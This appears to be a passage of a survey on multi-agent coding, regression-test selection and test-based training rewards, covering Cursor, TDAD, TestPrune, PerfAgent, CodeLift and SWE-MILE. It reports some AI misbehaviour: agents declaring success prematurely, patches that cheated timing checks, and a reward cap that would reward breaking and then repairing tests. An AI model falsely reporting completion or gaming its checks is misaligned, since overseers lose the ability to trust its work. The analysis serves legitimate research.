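Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, used a larger team of agents to build a web browser. In its first attempts, Cursor found that a single agent often declared success when it was far from finished, and dividing the work among several agents produced more code but not much better results. A later version separated planning from coding and had a "judge" agent decide after each cycle whether to continue. Cursor reports that hundreds of agents wrote over a million lines in about a week, all pushing to the same branch "with minimal conflicts".

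The project had problems despite the low number of conflicts. Willison, a software developer and blogger, points out that when Cursor announced the browser, its public CI checks were failing and it had no build instructions. Cursor fixed both problems within days. Failing checks can have many causes, so they don't prove that the agents had broken working features, but at first outsiders had no easy way to build the program.

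Cursor then rebuilt its system and compared the old and new versions on a task whose result could be tested as a whole. As Lin describes in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, agents had to recreate the database SQLite in Rust from its 835-page manual, without internet access or the original code. Cursor graded the results on millions of queries with known answers and never told the agents that this test existed.

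After four hours, the new system's databases passed between 73% and 85% of the test, depending on the models used. The old system's runs ranged from 11% to 77%, and Cursor had to pause one before the end of its second hour. Every setup of the new system eventually reached 100%.

In the paused run, the old system used Grok 4.5 and made 68,000 commits in two hours, producing more than 70,000 merge conflicts. One file, which 1,173 agents had edited, accounted for 7,771 of them. The program ended up with 54 packages, including three for SQL, because planners who didn't know about each other had designed the same component. With the same model, the new system had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours and kept to nine packages.

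Several changes to the system are meant to help the parts fit together. Planning agents now make the design decisions themselves, and no two of them may decide the same question. They record decisions in shared documents, and code that depends on a decision contains a reference to it that the compiler checks. When two agents' edits conflict, a neutral third agent resolves the conflict. Other agents review the work, some with the author's full record and some with only the code.

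The new system lets agents break shared code deliberately. An agent can change a central function and leave a comment explaining the change. The compiler then rejects every piece of code that relied on the old version, and the agents responsible for those pieces read the comment and update their work. In Rust, the compiler would catch both callers of `find_price`, including `ships_free`, which fails silently in Python. Like AECP's checker, it would miss the outdated prices in the cache example.

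Lin's comparison can't show which of these changes mattered most, because Cursor introduced them together. With Fable 5 as the planner, the old and new systems both eventually produced a database that passed the whole test, but the old system's had 64,305 lines of code and the new system's had 9,908. The larger database would probably be much harder to maintain, which the test queries don't measure.

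### Avoiding conflict by avoiding shared work

Fewer conflicts can also mean that the agents hardly worked together. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes teams of 10 to 80 agents that spent 12 hours building a fantasy game. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, larger teams merged a much smaller share of their pull requests. Teams of 80 opened 876 pull requests with Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6 but closed few of them, often because the pull requests conflicted.

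The more recent Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview merged most of their work, but mostly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 had a high merge rate while its agents substantially shared files. Whatever the merge rate, none of the games were good, because they were all hard to understand and didn't run at a speed that suits people. Keeping agents to separate files also doesn't prevent mismatches like the one between `load_orders` and `count_items`.

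### A thousand agents and an exact interface

The largest team, described in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026), had 1,000 agents: one lead and 999 helpers. They wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. This task made mismatches between the agents' parts unusually easy to prevent.

The agents received 60 statements to prove, the definitions used in those statements, and 47 smaller results that earlier agents had already proved. Each agent worked on its own branch and asked to merge its work into the main branch, where a grader checked the proofs. A shared database recorded which agent was doing what. Losing track of these assignments had ruined early attempts at the same proof, before Anthropic's first success in September 2026.

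The proofs are in Lean, a language in which the computer checks every step. A Lean statement specifies exactly what its proof must establish, so once one agent has proved it, any other agent can rely on it without reading the proof. Replacing the proof with a shorter one can't affect anything that uses the statement. For the September version, Anthropic kept statements and proofs in separate files.

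Most software has nothing as strict. The signature of `find_price` doesn't specify that the price is in cents, that an unknown item raises an error, or that `ships_free` compares the result with zero. A thousand agents working on an ordinary program would need tests for these assumptions, and somebody would first have to think of those tests.

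## Can agents avoid regressions by running the right tests as they work?

Many programs already have tests for some of the assumptions that one part makes about another, and an agent can run them before it submits a patch. In the shop example, a test for `total` would have failed when the agent ran it, and the agent could have updated `cart.py` straight away. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* recommends running the tests from earlier tasks because a fault is easier to repair at the step that caused it, but its experiment didn't test this advice.

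The simplest approach is to run the whole test suite after every edit, but that is slow. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (Chen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) reports that a full run took almost 24 minutes on average on SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified, and over 37 minutes for scikit-learn. An agent that ran an average suite ten times would spend about four hours waiting. Running only the tests next to the edited file is fast, but those tests often miss breakage in distant code that calls it.

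Older agents often chose badly when they had to pick the tests themselves. In *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability*, Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) traced five agents running on GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They checked whether the test files each agent ran included any of the benchmark's own regression tests. MASAI's did in 4% of cases and Agentless's in 45%. AutoCodeRover's always did, but only because it runs every test. Agents resolved more of the tasks on which they ran relevant tests, but this correlation doesn't show that running the tests helped, because an agent that finds the right tests has probably also found the right code.

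Agents can also have trouble running tests. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that failed eight times to start one Django test because it kept using the wrong command. Another agent reran the same group of tests 22 times without changing the code, until it ran out of steps.

### Finding the tests that a change affects

Regression test selection means running only the tests that a change could affect. A selection method is "safe" if it never leaves out a test that could reveal a regression, and "effective" if it saves a lot of time. Most methods use a graph of which code depends on which. Suppose the shop has three tests, and an arrow means "uses":

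```
test_price   ->  find_price
test_total   ->  total  ->  find_price
test_orders  ->  load_orders
```

If a patch changes `find_price`, the method follows the arrows from each test. The first two tests reach the changed function and the third doesn't, so the agent runs two tests instead of three. In symbols, if Δ is the set of changed functions and reach(t) is everything that test t can reach, then

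selected tests = { t : reach(t) ∩ Δ ≠ ∅ }

The graph finds `test_total` even though that test is for a different file and doesn't mention `find_price`. It can't find a test for `ships_free` because nobody has written one that reaches it.

Agents may be able to skip most tests. *Names Are All You Need* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2026) cites an estimate that only about 8 to 17% of tests are relevant to a typical change. But working out which tests depend on which code is hard, at least in Python. Importing one Python module often runs code from much of the package, so a dependency graph of whole files links almost every test to almost everything. A graph of function calls is more precise, but a leading tool for building one found only 49% of the calls that programs made when run.

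Wang, Pradel and Liu, who also built PatchDiff, get around this by matching names. Their tool, NameRTS, assumes that any use of a name could refer to anything defined under that name, then removes some links that look impossible or have no support in earlier test runs. On 500 commits from ten projects, it skipped 69.9% of the test files and cut testing time by 45.6%. It selected every affected test for 99.6% of the commits, compared with 76.6% for an older tool, BabelRTS. The study did not include coding agents, so it shows that safe selection is feasible in Python but not that agents use it well.

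### Giving the agent a map of the tests

In March 2026, Alonso, Yovine and Braberman tried this with an agent in *TDAD*. Their tool, also called TDAD (Test-Driven Agentic Development), reads a Python project and builds a graph of its files, functions, classes and tests. The links record which functions call each other, which files import each other, which classes inherit from others, and which code each test exercises. TDAD infers the test links mostly from file names, so it connects `test_cart.py` to `cart.py`.

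When a file changes, TDAD looks for routes from the tests to the changed code and scores each one:

score = 0.7 × (weight of the route) + 0.3 × (confidence in the link)

| Route from the test to the change | Weight | Confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests the changed code directly | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.965 |
| Depends on the changed file | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.710 |
| Reaches the changed code through one to three calls | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.658 |
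| Imports the changed file | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.485 |

`test_total` calls `find_price` through `total`, so when `find_price` changes, this call route gives the test a score of 0.7 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.56 = 0.658, which TDAD treats as medium priority. If several routes lead to the same test, TDAD keeps the highest score. By default it selects at most 50 tests.

The agent gets a text file, the test map, instead of the graph. Each line of the map pairs a source file with a related test file. The agent also gets 20 lines of instructions to fix the bug, look up the related tests in the map, run them and repair any failures.

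Alonso and colleagues compared three conditions on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. In the first, the agent got the ordinary prompt. In the second, the prompt also told it to write tests before code, a practice known as test-driven development. In the third, it got test-driven instructions and the map.

| | Ordinary prompt | Told to write tests first | With the test map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks resolved | 31 | 31 | 29 |
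| Patches submitted (not empty) | 86 | 75 | 74 |
| Regression tests broken | 562 of 9,245 | 799 of 8,040 | 155 of 8,536 |
| Test-level regression rate | 6.08% | 9.94% | 1.82% |
| Patches that broke at least one test | 26 (30.2%) | 25 (33.3%) | 25 (33.8%) |
| Patches that broke every test | 3 | 5 | 1 |

The paper's main result is a 70% fall in the test-level regression rate, from 6.08% to 1.82%. It also argues that agents need to know which tests to check, and that telling them what procedure to follow without giving them this information can do harm.

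### Two tasks account for most of the improvement

About a third of patches broke something in both test-driven conditions, slightly more than with the ordinary prompt. (The paper's table gives 33.3% for the map condition, but its text says 25 of 74, which is 33.8%.) A survey, *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026), accepts that the test-level regression rate fell in this study but finds no matching fall in the share of patches with regressions, and no general gain in resolved tasks.

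Alonso and colleagues prefer the test-level rate because it distinguishes a patch that breaks 322 tests from one that breaks a single test. In a sample of this size, though, a few very bad patches can decide the result. The map condition had 407 fewer broken tests than the ordinary prompt, and 390 of those came from two tasks in Astropy, an astronomy library:

- On the first task, the ordinary agent broke all 322 regression tests and the agent with the map broke 12.
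- On the second, the ordinary agent broke all 80, while the agent with the map submitted an empty patch, which doesn't count towards the regression rate.

Without these two tasks, the ordinary agent broke 160 of 8,843 tests (1.8%) and the agent with the map broke 143 of 8,214 (1.7%). The other 98 tasks therefore provide little evidence that the map helps, although dropping the most extreme tasks after seeing the results isn't a fair test of the map either.

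The map probably doesn't explain the results on the two Astropy tasks either. On the first task, the agent given only the test-first instructions broke just 4 tests, fewer than the agent with the map. When a patch breaks every test, the cause is usually a fault that stops the code from loading, which running almost any test would reveal.

The apparent harm from instructing agents to write tests first also depends on a few patches, with four accounting for 683 of the 799 broken tests. On two of those four tasks, the ordinary agent submitted no patch, so it could not have broken any tests.

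Alonso and colleagues suggest that the agent with the map submitted more empty patches because it saw from the map that some changes were risky. But the agent without the map submitted almost as many when told to write tests first (25 against 26), so the extra instructions are a more likely cause than the map.

The paper also reports that no patch in any condition both resolved its issue and broke a regression test. If that is right, every patch that broke a regression test also failed its target tests, so the experiment contained none of the patches that matter most in practice, which pass their target tests but break other code. However, this result may follow from SWE-bench's success rule, because a patch that breaks a regression test can't count as resolved.

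The model was Qwen3-Coder 30B, compressed to about four bits per parameter to run on consumer hardware. It could hold only 32,000 tokens of text at once, and long instructions take up room it needs for code. Alonso and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may not have this problem. In a second experiment, with a different small model and 25 tasks, they found no regressions with or without the map, so that experiment can't show whether the map prevents them.

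TDAD is a sensible application of test selection, and its map may well help. But these results don't establish that it does.

### Choosing between finished patches

An earlier approach used regression tests to choose among many patches after the model had written them. *Agentless* (2024), the repair pipeline mentioned above, generated 40 candidate patches for each task. It ran the project's existing tests on the original code and kept those that passed. A language model then removed tests whose expected results a correct fix might change. Agentless kept the candidates that failed the fewest of the remaining tests, filtered them with a generated test that reproduced the bug, and submitted the most common patch among those left.

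With GPT-4o, Agentless solved 77 of the 300 SWE-bench Lite tasks by choosing the most common of its 40 candidate patches. Adding the regression tests raised this to 81, and adding the reproduction tests raised it to 96. With the benchmark's own list of regression tests, it would have solved 98, only two more. At least one candidate was correct on 126 tasks, so an imperfect list of regression tests doesn't explain most of the cases where Agentless had a correct patch but didn't choose it.

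Choosing between finished patches can't repair any of them, however. If all 40 candidates break `total`, Agentless can only submit the one that breaks the least. An agent that sees the failure while still working can change its patch.

### Test results while the agent works

Chen, Ahmed and colleagues built TestPrune, which selects tests before the agent has written a patch. A language model predicts from the issue which functions are at fault and picks about ten test files. TestPrune then measures which lines each test runs and keeps a small set that covers the suspected functions. The final set averages 9 tests and takes 52 seconds to run. About 63% of these tests exercise the functions that needed fixing.

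The researchers gave two agents a tool to run these tests, and told them to use it at the start and again after writing a patch. Both agents resolved more tasks:

| Agent and model | Benchmark | Without the tool | With the tool | Newly solved | No longer solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | SWE-bench Lite | 170 of 300 | 186 of 300 | 24 | 8 |
| Trae Agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | SWE-bench Verified | 325 of 500 | 351 of 500 | 43 | 17 |

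Both gains are unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.008 and p = 0.001), and the average cost per task fell by 23% and 8%. This is better evidence than TDAD's because the effect is spread over many tasks. But the gains are in resolved tasks rather than regressions, and the tests also helped agents find the faulty code and write their own tests.

One Django task shows how the tool can prevent a regression. The bug affected database queries that followed a chain of several relations. The agent's first fix corrected those queries but broke queries with a single relation. With the selected tests, the agent noticed the breakage at step 51 and had a correct fix by step 57. Without them, it noticed at step 64, spent more than 50 further steps fixing and breaking the code again, and submitted a wrong patch.

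Agents given the selected tests failed some tasks they had solved without them, mainly because the tests all passed without covering the actual bug. The agents took this as proof that the work was done and stopped early. TestPrune's small test sets can also miss regressions in distant callers. If dozens of tests run the same lines of `find_price`, TestPrune keeps only a few and may drop the one that checks the caller the patch has broken.

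### Making code faster without breaking it

*PerfAgent* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about the effect on regressions. In its tasks, an agent must make part of a program run faster without changing what it does, so an incorrect patch is nearly always a regression.

PerfAgent lets the agent submit up to five attempts. After each one, it rebuilds the program and runs the tests that the patch affects. It selects them with `pytest-testmon`, which records which Python code each test runs and reruns a test only if that code has changed. PerfAgent sends any failures back to the agent and can also send results from a profiler, which measures where a program spends its time. At the end, it keeps the fastest patch.

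Test selection cut the number of tests by 66 to 99% on the GSO benchmark and by 47 to 98% on the SWE-fficiency-Lite benchmark. For the data library pandas on SWE-fficiency-Lite, the average fell from about 165,000 tests to about 32,000.

The next table shows results with GPT-5.1. The last two columns give the share of tasks where a patch was correct and roughly matched a human expert's speed, excluding patches that cheated the timing.

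| Feedback between attempts | Correct, GSO | Correct, SWE-fficiency-Lite | Expert speed, GSO | Expert speed, SWE-fficiency-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing only | 91.2% | 80% | 29.4% | 46% |
| Timing and tests | 96.1% | 93% | 20.6% | 46% |
| Timing and profiler | 95.1% | 83% | 34.4% | 57% |
| All three | 96.1% | 90% | 39.2% | 74% |

Correctness was higher with tests than without in all four comparisons, by 1 to 13 percentage points. Deng and colleagues ran each setup only once on about 100 tasks, so only the largest gain, from 80% to 93%, is unlikely to be due to chance.

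That rise is also the weakest evidence about unseen behaviour, because SWE-fficiency-Lite checks correctness with tests from the project's existing suite, which also supplied the agent's feedback. GSO uses hidden tests, and the gains there were 5 points without the profiler and 1 point with it.

Test feedback without the profiler also seems to have made the agent more cautious on GSO. The share of tasks with a clear speedup fell from 67.6% to 47.1%, so some of the gain in correctness may have come from the agent attempting less. With the profiler added, the agent made bigger improvements and correctness stayed high.

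Part of the cut in testing on GSO seems to come from `pytest-testmon` missing relevant tests, because it tracks only Python code. In 59% of GSO tasks, the expert's solution also changed code in another language, such as C or Rust. For NumPy, a numerical library with a lot of C code, the average fell from 34,458 tests to 109. On the two llama-cpp tasks, PerfAgent selected no tests. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that regressions in such code can slip through between attempts.

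### Repair without a failing test

Test results also tell an agent when to leave the code alone. Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, studied what happens without them. They gave a model a program, asked it to fix any bugs, and then gave it the result with the same request, over and over. The model saw no tests and none of the earlier versions. They measured two rates:

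damage rate = P(program is incorrect after the step | it was correct before)

repair rate = P(program is correct after the step | it was incorrect before)

For runs without random sampling, the table shows the damage rate when the starting program was correct and the repair rate when it was incorrect.

| Model and type of edit | Damage rate | Repair rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one small edit per step | 29.3% | 2.3% |
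| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whole file rewritten | 16.5% | 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, one small edit per step | 42.4% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, whole file rewritten | 9.9% | 1.9% |

Damage was more common than repair in every row, and the gaps were by far the widest with small edits. With random sampling and whole-file rewrites, the damage and repair rates were both below 2%. Some runs never settled on one version of the code. In one, Gemini changed `l - k + 1` to `l - k` as a bug fix, then changed it back as another bug fix.

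The programs were single-file C++ answers to 20 programming-contest problems, with a median length of about 40 lines, so the tasks were far smaller than repository-scale work. Both models are small and old by current standards. The prompt didn't include the contest problem, so the model had to guess what the program was for. Coding agents normally have a bug report and can run the code, so there is little reason to expect them to damage 29% of the working programs they look at.

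The underlying habit does appear in real repositories, though, as the needless edits in FixedBench showed. In both settings, making a model less willing to edit can leave bugs unfixed. Wang-Lin and colleagues found a pattern in Qwen's internal activity that tracked whether it judged a program to be buggy. When they suppressed that pattern, the model stopped editing, which preserved every correct program but left every incorrect one broken. In FixedBench, giving agents permission to stop caused a similar problem on partly fixed bugs. A relevant failing test avoids this trade-off because it gives the agent a reason to edit a broken program but not a correct one.

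## How much can a regression or integration test tell a training reward about the whole task?

An agent can use test results to improve the patch it is writing. Reinforcement learning can also use them to change the model behind the agent. The model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and an algorithm makes the actions from high-scoring attempts more likely. If the score doesn't fall when a patch damages the rest of the codebase, the training doesn't discourage that damage.

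### From test results to a reward

A typical training step works like this:

1. The model attempts the same task several times, often 8 or 16, each time in a fresh copy of the repository.
2. A grader runs tests on each final patch and turns the results into a number, the reward.
3. The algorithm compares each reward with the average reward of the other attempts. The difference is called the advantage.
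4. Actions from attempts with a positive advantage become more likely, and actions from attempts with a negative advantage become less likely.

Suppose one of eight attempts gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0. The successful attempt has an advantage of 1, and each failed one has an advantage of 0 − 1/7 ≈ −0.14. If all eight fail, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the task, even if one patch was nearly right. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a pass-or-fail reward gives the strongest signal when about half of the attempts pass.

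In each of the following training reports, the reward depends partly on regression tests, but the graders run only tests chosen for the task, not the project's full test suite.

Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes training a coding agent from Qwen3-32B. (The agent is unrelated to the DeepSWE benchmark that TestJack examined.) A patch gets a reward of 1 if it passes every test in a selected sample of the target and regression tests within five minutes, and 0 otherwise. SWE-bench's official evaluation allows 30 minutes.

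Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeLift*, compare several rewards. Write oₜ for the result of test t, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and m for the number of target and regression tests attached to the task. The two simplest rewards are:

all-or-nothing reward = o₁ × o₂ × … × oₘ

pass-rate reward = (o₁ + o₂ + … + oₘ) / m

The lists can be short. Three tasks the paper describes, from pandas, NumPy and the web library aiohttp, have 9, 8 and 66 tests.

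Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MILE*, also give each finished patch an all-or-nothing reward based on its target and regression tests. They add smaller rewards for individual steps, using a progress score:

progress = p − 0.1 × [1 if any regression test fails, otherwise 0] − 0.5 × b

Here p is the share of target tests that pass and b is the share of regression tests that fail. The fixed penalty of 0.1 is there because a single regression among hundreds of tests would otherwise hardly change the score.

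### One damaged patch, eight scores

Suppose a task has three subtasks with four target tests each, and 200 regression tests. One patch completes all three subtasks but breaks two regression tests. Another completes two subtasks and breaks nothing. A third is empty. These are their scores under eight rules:

| Scoring rule | All subtasks done, 2 tests broken | Two subtasks done, none broken | Empty patch |
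|---|---|---|---|
| Each subtask's own tests | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Share of regression tests passed | 0.99 | 1 | 1 |
| Share of all tests passed | 0.991 | 0.981 | 0.943 |
| Harmonic mean of the target and regression shares | 0.995 | 0.8 | 0 |
| SWE-MILE's progress score | 0.895 | 0.667 | 0 |
| CodeLift's score, if these are the only attempts | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| SWE-EVO's Fix Rate (explained below) | 0 | 0.667 | 0 |
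| All or nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The patch that broke something gets perfect subtask scores. It correctly fails under all-or-nothing scoring, but gets the same 0 as doing no work.

If the reward is the share of all tests passed, an empty patch already scores 0.943, so an agent has little to gain by attempting the task and a lot to lose if it breaks shared code. When Xu and colleagues trained a model with this reward, the average penalty for a patch that made things worse was 3.71 times the average gain for one that made progress. In the batches they examined, 58.3% of the positive training signal went to patches that left the pass rate unchanged. The model soon scored lower than it had before training, and they stopped the run.

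CodeLift avoids this by grouping tests that pass and fail on the same attempts and weighting each group based on how many distinct kinds of patch fail it. In the table, all three patches pass the same 198 regression tests, so those tests get no weight. The two broken tests form one group with a weight of 0.25. The penalty for regressions then depends less on how many other tests the project has.

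However, if every attempt breaks the same two tests, none of these rules discourages the damage, because each attempt loses the same amount and the advantages don't change. This could easily happen with a distant caller like `ships_free`, which a model may overlook every time, even if a test covers it.

The rules also differ on whether the complete patch with two regressions ranks above the incomplete patch with none. Which patch is better depends on what the two failing tests check. A wrong price at checkout is worse than a missing feature, but a changed log message probably isn't, and all the rules treat both regressions the same.

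### Fix Rate and SWE-EVO

Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-EVO*, introduced Fix Rate to measure partial progress on large tasks without giving credit to patches that break things. If F is the set of target tests and P the set of regression tests, then for each task:

Fix Rate = (number of tests in F that pass) / (number of tests in F), if every test in P passes

Fix Rate = 0, if any test in P fails

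Fix Rate equals 1 exactly when the task counts as resolved under SWE-bench's rule. Fix Rate was designed for evaluation, but it would also work as a training reward.

SWE-EVO has 48 tasks from seven Python projects. In each, the agent gets one release of a project and the notes for the next, along with the text of any linked issues and pull requests, and has to make all the changes. The developers' own patches edit 21 files on average. The average task has about 81 target tests and 793 regression tests. Le and colleagues ran 18 models in two agent frameworks. The table shows five of them:

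| Model | Resolved, OpenHands | Fix Rate, OpenHands | Resolved, SWE-agent | Fix Rate, SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 25.00% | 33.89% | 25.00% | 33.98% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.75% | 23.43% | 22.92% | 30.21% |
| GLM-4.7 | 4.17% | 5.19% | 39.58% | 45.87% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.08% | 4.65% | 10.42% | 14.79% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.08% | 2.08% | 6.25% | 7.88% |

The SWE-EVO paper calls GPT-5.4 the best model, at 25%, but its results show GLM-4.7 and GLM-5 well ahead in SWE-agent, at 39.58% and 37.50%. Both did badly in OpenHands, so their scores depend heavily on the software around the model. With only 48 tasks, a score of 25% has a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 39%. The tasks are clearly hard, though. GPT-5.2 solved 72.8% of SWE-bench Verified, while roughly 64% of the SWE-EVO tasks went unsolved by every combination of model and framework.

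Fix Rate distinguishes some models that have the same resolve rate. In OpenHands, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b each resolved one task, but only GPT-4.1 earned any partial credit on the other tasks. A Fix Rate of 0 is still ambiguous, because it can mean that the agent fixed nothing or that it fixed almost everything and broke one old test, which is a real risk with 793 regression tests.

### Using regression tests as the only judge

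Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, directly test how much regression tests can show without target tests. They collected successful patches by 18 models on SWE-bench Verified and split each patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines. To find out whether a block was needed, they removed it and reran the task's target and regression tests. They also ran extra probes, written by a language model, to look for useful behaviour that those tests miss. A block counted as needed if removing it made a test fail, or if the probes showed that it changed the program's behaviour in the same way as the developer's patch.

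They then trimmed 6,724 successful patches, removing a block of code whenever the existing regression tests, the only check used, still passed without it. This removed 4,047 blocks, of which 2,540 were needed, and only 80.7% of the patches still worked afterwards. The procedure never removed a patch's last block, so the 3,781 patches with a single block were unchanged. About 44% of the other 2,943 stopped working.

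Regression tests already pass without the new feature, so they normally still pass if someone deletes it. The shop's old tests would pass whether `load_orders` and `count_items` were compatible, incompatible or missing.

Tests that cover the new behaviour help avoid removing needed code. Goel and colleagues could rerun the agent's own tests reliably for 2,495 of the patches. On these, trimming with regression tests alone removed 951 needed blocks, and adding the agent's tests reduced that to about 460. Another approach was to ask the model to justify each edit in its finished patch and drop the edits it couldn't justify. This led to fewer mistakes than trimming with tests, but it found only 35.5% of the unneeded blocks.

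The study also found that the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer, though most of the extra edits were tests (61%) or documentation (13%). On average, 11% of the blocks of code in an agent's patch were unneeded according to the task's tests, and 89% of the unneeded blocks that the researchers probed changed the program's behaviour. These unneeded blocks could cause regressions, as could the needless edits in FixedBench.

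Whether agents over-edit more than developers depends on the check used. With the task's tests alone, an average of 88.7% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were needed, compared with 86.4% for developers. With the extra probes, agents did 4.5 points worse than developers.

### What the full set of tests leaves out

Adding the target tests makes the reward much more informative, but gaps remain. Goel and colleagues could remove 33% of the blocks in the developers' patches, one at a time, without failing any of the task's full set of tests. With the probes, that share fell to 3%. An agent could therefore leave out many of the developers' useful edits and still get a reward of 1.

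They also planted 1,962 small bugs in agents' patched code. The existing tests in the test files that the agents had edited caught 45.6% of the bugs, and the task's full set of tests caught 77.1%. An all-or-nothing reward based on the full set would have missed the other 22.9%, although some of the planted changes may have been harmless. Tests are also a poor measure of other qualities that matter to users and maintainers. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) notes that a program can meet its functional requirements and still have security flaws or be hard to understand.

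Unstable tests cause the opposite error. If each of 793 regression tests had a 0.01% chance of failing at random, about 8% of correct patches would get an all-or-nothing reward of 0. The model would then learn to avoid whatever it did in those attempts. One false failure among hundreds of tests would barely change a pass-rate reward.

Running every test would also take a lot of computing time. In one training run for fixing issues, Cui and colleagues made 9,600 attempts and tested 38,330 intermediate versions of the code. Each test run took 7.3 seconds on average, or about 78 hours in total. If each had taken 24 minutes, the average for a full suite in the TestPrune study, the total would have been more than 15,000 hours. Graders can run many tests in parallel, but the computing time helps explain why training uses short lists of tests and strict time limits.

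Old tests can also fail a valid change. The grader leaves out any test that the developer's patch broke on purpose, but a different good solution may break one of the remaining tests. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which 45 of 177 correct patches were written differently from the developer's, some changing different parts of the program. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) reports that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored much lower when the task description left out the detailed requirements and interface. It attributes the drop to tests that accept only a narrow set of solutions. If a reward uses such tests, training favours guessing the developer's choices over finding a sound design.

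### Which action or part was at fault?

Even a perfect test of the finished program gives only one result for an attempt that may have involved a hundred actions. In the simplest training setup, every action gets the same advantage. Together AI describes an agent that finds the right fix in its first ten steps and then edits random files. If the final patch happens to pass, training reinforces the random edits too. The team therefore excluded attempts that reached a time, step or length limit, so the agent had to submit its work deliberately to earn a reward.

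A failed test run can also penalise correct work. In one *CodeLift* task, the agent had to make NumPy recognise version numbers such as 10.0.1. Its first edit passed all eight tests, but the agent then rewrote the same code and made five of them fail. A reward based only on the final patch would have discouraged the correct edit as much as the harmful one. *CodeLift* also scores the code as it stood each time the agent ran its own tests, which gave the first edit an advantage of +0.14 and the rewrite −0.52.

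CodeLift's scoring is still imprecise. In an aiohttp task, an agent added a correct version check but forgot to import a name it used, and two more tests failed. Its next edit added the import and solved the task. CodeLift gave the earlier stretch of work an advantage of −0.86, which also penalized the version check that the final solution kept.

SWE-MILE tests the code after every edit. It repeats each edit in a second copy of the repository and runs the tests there while the agent keeps working, which adds only about two seconds per attempt. The reward for a step is 0.2 times the change in the progress score. An edit that breaks two of 200 regression tests lowers the score by 0.105, so the penalty is 0.021. The final result has a much larger effect, since its advantage can be as low as −1.

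Cui and colleagues argue that when changes in progress are rewarded, an agent gains nothing by breaking code and then repairing it, because the loss and the gain cancel out. This holds for the basic version of the rule. When the agent writes a whole repository, though, they cap the change counted in each step at a gain of 3 tests or a loss of 6. Breaking 30 tests in one step would then count as a loss of 6, while repairing them three at a time would count as a total gain of 30. They don't report any agent doing this, but the caps create an incentive for it.

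The same problem arises when an agent gets several tries at a task. *FC-SWE* (2026) includes a comparison run that gives every try the final try's reward. If the first try fails and the second succeeds, both get a reward of 1.

When parts are written separately, it may be impossible, even in principle, to tell from an integration test which part is at fault. Changing either `load_orders` or `count_items` would fix their mismatch, so replacing the parts one at a time would make both look equally at fault. ParallACT's integration tests have the same limitation.

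It is also hard to learn a shared format from the joint result alone. Suppose the first agent produces dictionaries with probability p, and the second expects dictionaries with probability q and tuples otherwise. If the format is the only thing that can go wrong, the chance that the integration test passes is:

S = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Raising p changes S at a rate of 2q − 1. If the second agent expects each format half the time, the rate is 0, so the first agent has nothing to learn from. Once the second agent begins to favour one format, the first has a reason to match it. If a contract fixes the format as dictionaries, q is 1 and the first agent gets a clear signal from the start. The contract also makes clear which agent is at fault when one of them breaks it.

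Le and colleagues chose not to divide SWE-EVO's tasks into separate pull requests. They acknowledge that dividing them would allow clearer feedback along the way, but it would also make the benchmark more like a series of single-issue repairs.

### Evidence from training

None of these training reports isolates the effect of regression tests. That would require training the same model twice, once with regression tests in the reward and once with target tests alone. The existing comparisons either change how regression tests count toward the reward or change several things at once.

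Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B with each of several rewards. These are the average success rates for a single attempt:

| Reward | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro, Python tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.00% | 12.17% |
| All or nothing | 34.63% | 16.54% |
| Harmonic mean of the target and regression shares | 34.45% | 16.92% |
| CodeLift, final patch only | 35.83% | 19.88% |
| CodeLift, with intermediate versions | 38.30% | 20.16% |

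Balancing the target and regression tests with a harmonic mean prevented the collapse that the pass-rate reward caused, but did no better than the all-or-nothing reward. The full CodeLift method gained 3.67 points over all-or-nothing on SWE-bench Verified, with a 95% interval from 2.10 to 5.28. That interval doesn't cover differences between training runs, because Xu and colleagues trained each version only once. Late in training, the share of tests passed also dropped less often and by smaller amounts during an attempt with the full method than with the all-or-nothing reward. All the rewards in the table include regression tests, so the benefit comes from how CodeLift scores them and assigns credit.

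SWE-MILE raised the success rate of Qwen3.5-9B on SWE-bench Verified from 53.6% to 63.8%. Without the test-based step rewards, it reached 60.7%. Removing those rewards took away both the credit for fixing target tests and the penalty for regressions, so the 3.1-point difference doesn't show how much the penalty contributed. Both versions included regression tests in the final all-or-nothing reward.

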